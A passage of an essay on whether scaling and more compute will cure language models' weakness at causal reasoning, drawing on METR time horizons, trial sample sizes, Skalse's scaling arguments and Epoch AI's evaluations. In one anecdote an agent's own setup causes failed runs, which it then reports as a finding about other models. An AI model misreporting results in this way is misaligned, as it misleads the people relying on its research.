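Checking can undo most of this. If a model gets a causal step right 60% of the time, and can check the result immediately and retry after a failure, the probability of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The extra reasoning compute makes up for the weakness without making the model better at the step itself. Without a check, the model would have no reliable way to choose among five different answers, and if all five attempts share a mistake, checking them won't produce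 a correct one. So progress on a task with quick, reliable feedback is weak evidence that the causal weakness has gone.

### When patients are the limit

Some checks are expensive. Suppose the hospital doubts its records and runs a trial of its drug. It expects 60% of patients to recover without the drug and 70% with it. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of patients it needs in each group is about:

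n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The second bracket measures how much recovery varies by luck. The formula doesn't include the size of the model that analyses the results. If recovery takes six months, the trial takes at least that long.

A better model can still reduce the number of patients needed for trials. Comparing patients of equal severity removes some of the chance variation and cuts the number to about 290 per group. A drug that raised recovery to 80% would need only about 80 per group, so finding stronger drugs makes trials smaller. The model can also avoid useless drugs. If one candidate in ten works, trials of the original size use about 8,800 patients for every working drug they detect. If half work, they use about 1,800. Even if every candidate worked, they would use about 880,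 and more compute could lower that figure only by leading to stronger drugs or better measurements.

AI research is unusual because its experiments run on computers, so compute can provide evidence as well as reasoning. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether a shortage of compute for experiments will hold back AI systems that do AI research. The evaluator METR estimates that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic, and Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks. If experiments took a fixed share f of the time, even instant thinking could speed up the work by at most 1/f, so a doubling means that f was no more than a half. In a medical project with two years of analysis and six years of trials, instant analysis would cut the total only from eight years to six. Davidson adds that a bottleneck could still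 appear later in AI research.

### Older arguments about scaling

Some arguments about the limits of scaling have little to do with causation. Joar Skalse's *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* (2023) collects ten reasons to doubt the scaling hypothesis, even a version that allows minor additions to existing methods. Skalse wanted to make the arguments better known and did not regard any of them as a strong refutation.

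The usual case for scaling is that a good enough predictor of text would need every intellectual skill, and that prediction improves smoothly with size. Skalse points out that even GPT-1 predicted the next word better than people do, so human-level prediction is clearly not good enough. It also isn't enough for a model to get there eventually, because a lookup table that stores every text it has seen, along with what came next, would also reach the lowest possible loss given unlimited data and memory. A method should be judged by how much data and compute it needs. The table needs an impossible amount, which makes it the most extreme case of the slower slope.

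Early success is also a poor guide to how far a method can go. Decision trees can classify 45% of the pictures in a standard image test, but nobody can get them to 99%. It is hard to tell in advance which skills a task needs. Many people expected a chess machine to need plans like "control the centre" to beat the best players, but searching through possible moves was enough. The same kind of search then failed at go. Causal reasoning could turn out to be dispensable, as plans were in chess, or progress could stop without it. The bad forecasts Skalse recounts are a reason for caution about either prediction.

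Other arguments concern what networks can represent. The philosopher Jerry Fodor observed that anyone who can think of a blue block on a red one can also think of a red block on a blue one, so thoughts must have parts that we can rearrange. Skalse suspects that ordinary training rarely gives networks representations with such parts. The same suspicion applies to structural causal models, which also have separable parts, since an intervention replaces a single equation. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network is evidence against this suspicion, because editing one arrow in its activations produced the right answers for the altered system.

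Skalse also distinguishes understanding from memorising. Roughly, a system understands a problem if it gives reasonable answers to any input, including inputs unlike its training data. A child who knows that multiplying by 0 gives 0, and that multiplying a digit by 11 repeats it, can pass some arithmetic tests without understanding multiplication. GPT-3 could play decent chess but could not find its way through a maze of about five locations described in words. Skalse's definition is close to what Richens and Everitt require of a robust agent, and their theorem implies that such an agent's choices would contain a causal model.

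One commenter objected that most of these arguments would also prove that people are not intelligent, since people forget things too and would struggle to find their way around in ten dimensions. Skalse answered that brains do not learn the way networks do, so an argument could apply to networks but not to brains. The same commenter thought that prediction would force a network to learn real skills. Suppose someone scrambles a sum and removes a number, leaving "= 32 44 +". The best guesses for the missing number are 76, 12 and −12, and finding them requires addition and subtraction. Skalse replied that a huge collection of shallow rules might also predict text well but generalise badly.

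For causal questions, each of them is right about different data. Learning causes helps a network predict text that reports many interventions, just as learning arithmetic helps it predict the scrambled sums, but it doesn't help with records like those of the two lamps.

Another commenter said that the leading companies had already stopped relying on size alone, and that ChatGPT had improved because of well-chosen training data. Skalse counted such changes as minor additions to the same method. Some of the post's examples went out of date quickly. Commenters argued over whether ChatGPT could multiply 1,024 by 2,047, and less than four years later AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics. The points about the lookup table and the ladder do not depend on any particular model, and they apply to causal ability as much as to any other ability.

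### Longer tasks

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success at a task that takes a person t hours is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

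The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take about seven hours.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

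The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models from METR's earlier data. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A steady rise in horizons therefore doesn't mean a steady rise in ability, which makes it hard to tell from this chart whether the rate of improvement in any one skill has changed.

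Even so, the time horizons are strong evidence against a hard limit. A task that takes an expert 27 hours has many steps. If a typical one included two causal steps that models got right only 60% of the time and couldn't check, they would complete it at most 36% of the time. They complete about half of such tasks. Either these tasks rarely need the kinds of causal inference that models do badly, or models can test their answers and try again. Most of the tasks involve software, so the second explanation probably accounts for much of the models' success.

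Models did worse when METR asked for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff had models design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are not direct evidence of a causal deficit, because neither task involves estimating an effect from confounded records. But designing a good test requires some of the same thinking, because the designer has to consider what besides the ability being tested could produce a high score.

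Work inside AI companies also looks harder than METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of about three hours, a ninth of METR's highest figure, although the models and tasks differ. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Confounding could be part of the reason, but so could vague instructions, unfamiliar code or missing background, and these comparisons don't separate their effects.

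### Proofs and programs

Some of the most impressive recent results are in mathematics. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on code kept out of training, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once that loss had fallen to about 0.76. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing each token from about 2.7 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing from about 2.1. The change looks small, so loss alone is a poor guide to what a model can do.

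These proofs are strong evidence against the idea that language models can only rearrange what people have already written, because they contain long chains of reasoning that nobody had found before. But proving a theorem doesn't involve hidden common causes or cases missing from the data. The premises are explicit, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof. A system that is very good at proofs might still choose the wrong variables to adjust for in a medical study.

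Programming is closer to causal inference, because finding a bug means finding a cause. Suppose a test passed a thousand changes ago and fails now. An agent can restore the version halfway between, run the test, and rule out half the history. If a single change broke the test, repeating this about ten times will find it, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This is real causal discovery, but under ideal conditions. A run may take seconds, whereas the hospital needs 700 patients and six months to settle one question.

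Bugs in live systems can be harder to trace. If an online shop becomes slow on the day an update and a sale both start, engineers can't tell from its records which one caused the slowdown. They would have to send some visitors to the old version at random and compare the speeds of the two versions. Companies can often do this, so even confounded software problems tend to be easier to settle than medical ones.

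Easy access to feedback does not guarantee success. In the same OpenAI figures that Udinmwen reports, the success rate was 79% for checks on training runs but only 25% for complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Such code is usually testable, so some other difficulty, such as the size of the system or the number of interacting parts, must explain the low score.

### A research group tests its own work

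*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In October 2026, the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. The work on every task would have needed revision if a person had submitted it.

One mistake was causal. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, mistaking an effect of its own setup for a property of the models. A shortage of data or money doesn't explain the error, because the agent could have raised the limit and rerun the experiment.

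This is a single anecdote, but it is interesting because GPT-6 Astra was also the best model in CausalDS at recognising when data could not identify an effect. The question there prompted it to consider whether an answer was possible, whereas in the pilot experiment it had to think of the alternative explanation unprompted. Agents in the drone game had the same difficulty, and did much better when they learned what kind of trap to expect.

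*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tested in November met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Relying on a first attempt hurts results when a step often fails, because the model would need to check and retry to recover.

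Most of the requirements have nothing to do with causation. In October, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 lost credit for a cluttered chart. The scores show that good benchmark results do not guarantee good research, but we can't tell from them how much of the shortfall is due to causal reasoning. The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores also suggests that how developers train their models matters a great deal for this kind of work.

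### Compute and better methods

Comparing this year's models with last year's does not measure the returns to compute alone, because developers have also improved their methods. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and experiments on AI do require it.

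Better methods can improve a model without improving its predictions of text. According to the Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures show that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss after the prediction stage, about 0.904. But on Anthropic's index of capabilities, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. The difference came from later training. So even if the prediction stage stopped adding causal ability at some point, that would not by itself limit the finished model.

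Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The post's best guess is that this requirement falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance of a figure between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because companies publish little about their training. Much of the improvement seems to come from better data, such as examples written by other models, rather than new designs.

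On a graph of capability against compute, an improvement can shift the whole curve or make it steeper. The post gives an example of a steeper curve from a comparison of transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. To reach the same loss, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a transformer when both were very small, and 26 times as much when the compute was thirty times larger. These networks were tiny by current standards, so the advantage at full scale is uncertain, but the example shows that when capability rises slowly with compute, the cause may be the method rather than the problem.

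A causal weakness that persists as compute grows could therefore still disappear within a few years. In the earlier illustration, each tenfold increase in compute removed a tenth of the causal errors. If software improvements alone were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute every year, and causal ability benefited as much as other skills, halving the errors would still take between six and seven years. A new kind of training data that made errors fall faster with compute could halve them much sooner. In a modest example, Dai and colleagues' small model overtook one eight times its size after training on causal questions.

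If practice on simulated causal systems removes the deficit, Pearl will have been right that predicting more text was not enough. Supporters of the scaling hypothesis could reply that such practice is an existing method, and that developers only have to do more of it. The two sides would then disagree about whether to call this scaling, but both would expect the next model to reason better about causes.

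### Two readings of fast progress

AI has improved quickly at so many kinds of work that a general ceiling now looks unlikely. These include mathematics, software and jobs where people have to judge the result. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges compare their work with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and that Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) reports that on a test of realistic legal work, the best OpenAI model completed none of the tasks in March 2026 and about 16% in November. If nearly all valuable work needed an ability that scale could not improve, these scores should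 have barely changed.

The same results are much weaker evidence about causal inference from confounded data, because hardly any of them required it. A client can see whether a drawing is good, and a lawyer can check whether a contract contains the right clause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have used a lot of reinforcement learning. It found no speed-up on another test, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of data there from before reasoning models.

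Forecasts made from such measures can be wrong in either direction. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the guess was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was close to the January guess, although METR had changed the tasks.

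Todd gives the best case for expecting progress to spread, arguing that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check and is improving quickly there too. In one test, models and experts score arguments in philosophy and decision theory. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. In another test, of research judgement, a model has to plan efficient experiments to improve an AI system, and scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026. Choosing experiments is one of the four causal abilities, so this result counts against a ceiling on it. However, these experiments run on a computer and return a clear score, so the test doesn't show how well a model would plan a study of a disease or a tax.

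Todd also argues that tasks are verifiable to different degrees, so current methods will work on slower tasks but take longer. This is right for questions that a trial can settle. A coding agent might go through ten rounds of trial and error in an hour, while an agent that relies on six-month trials would need five years for ten rounds, but both would learn from correct feedback.

A system that learns from ordinary records can draw the wrong causal conclusion, and more compute would not correct it. Scoring a model's advice against a hospital's raw totals would be quick and free, but if doctors gave a helpful drug mostly to sicker patients, the scores could reward advice against it. Much of what governments, companies and doctors know about their own decisions comes from records like these, so the returns to compute in such fields depend on whether the model, or somebody checking its work,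 accounts for who got the treatment and why.
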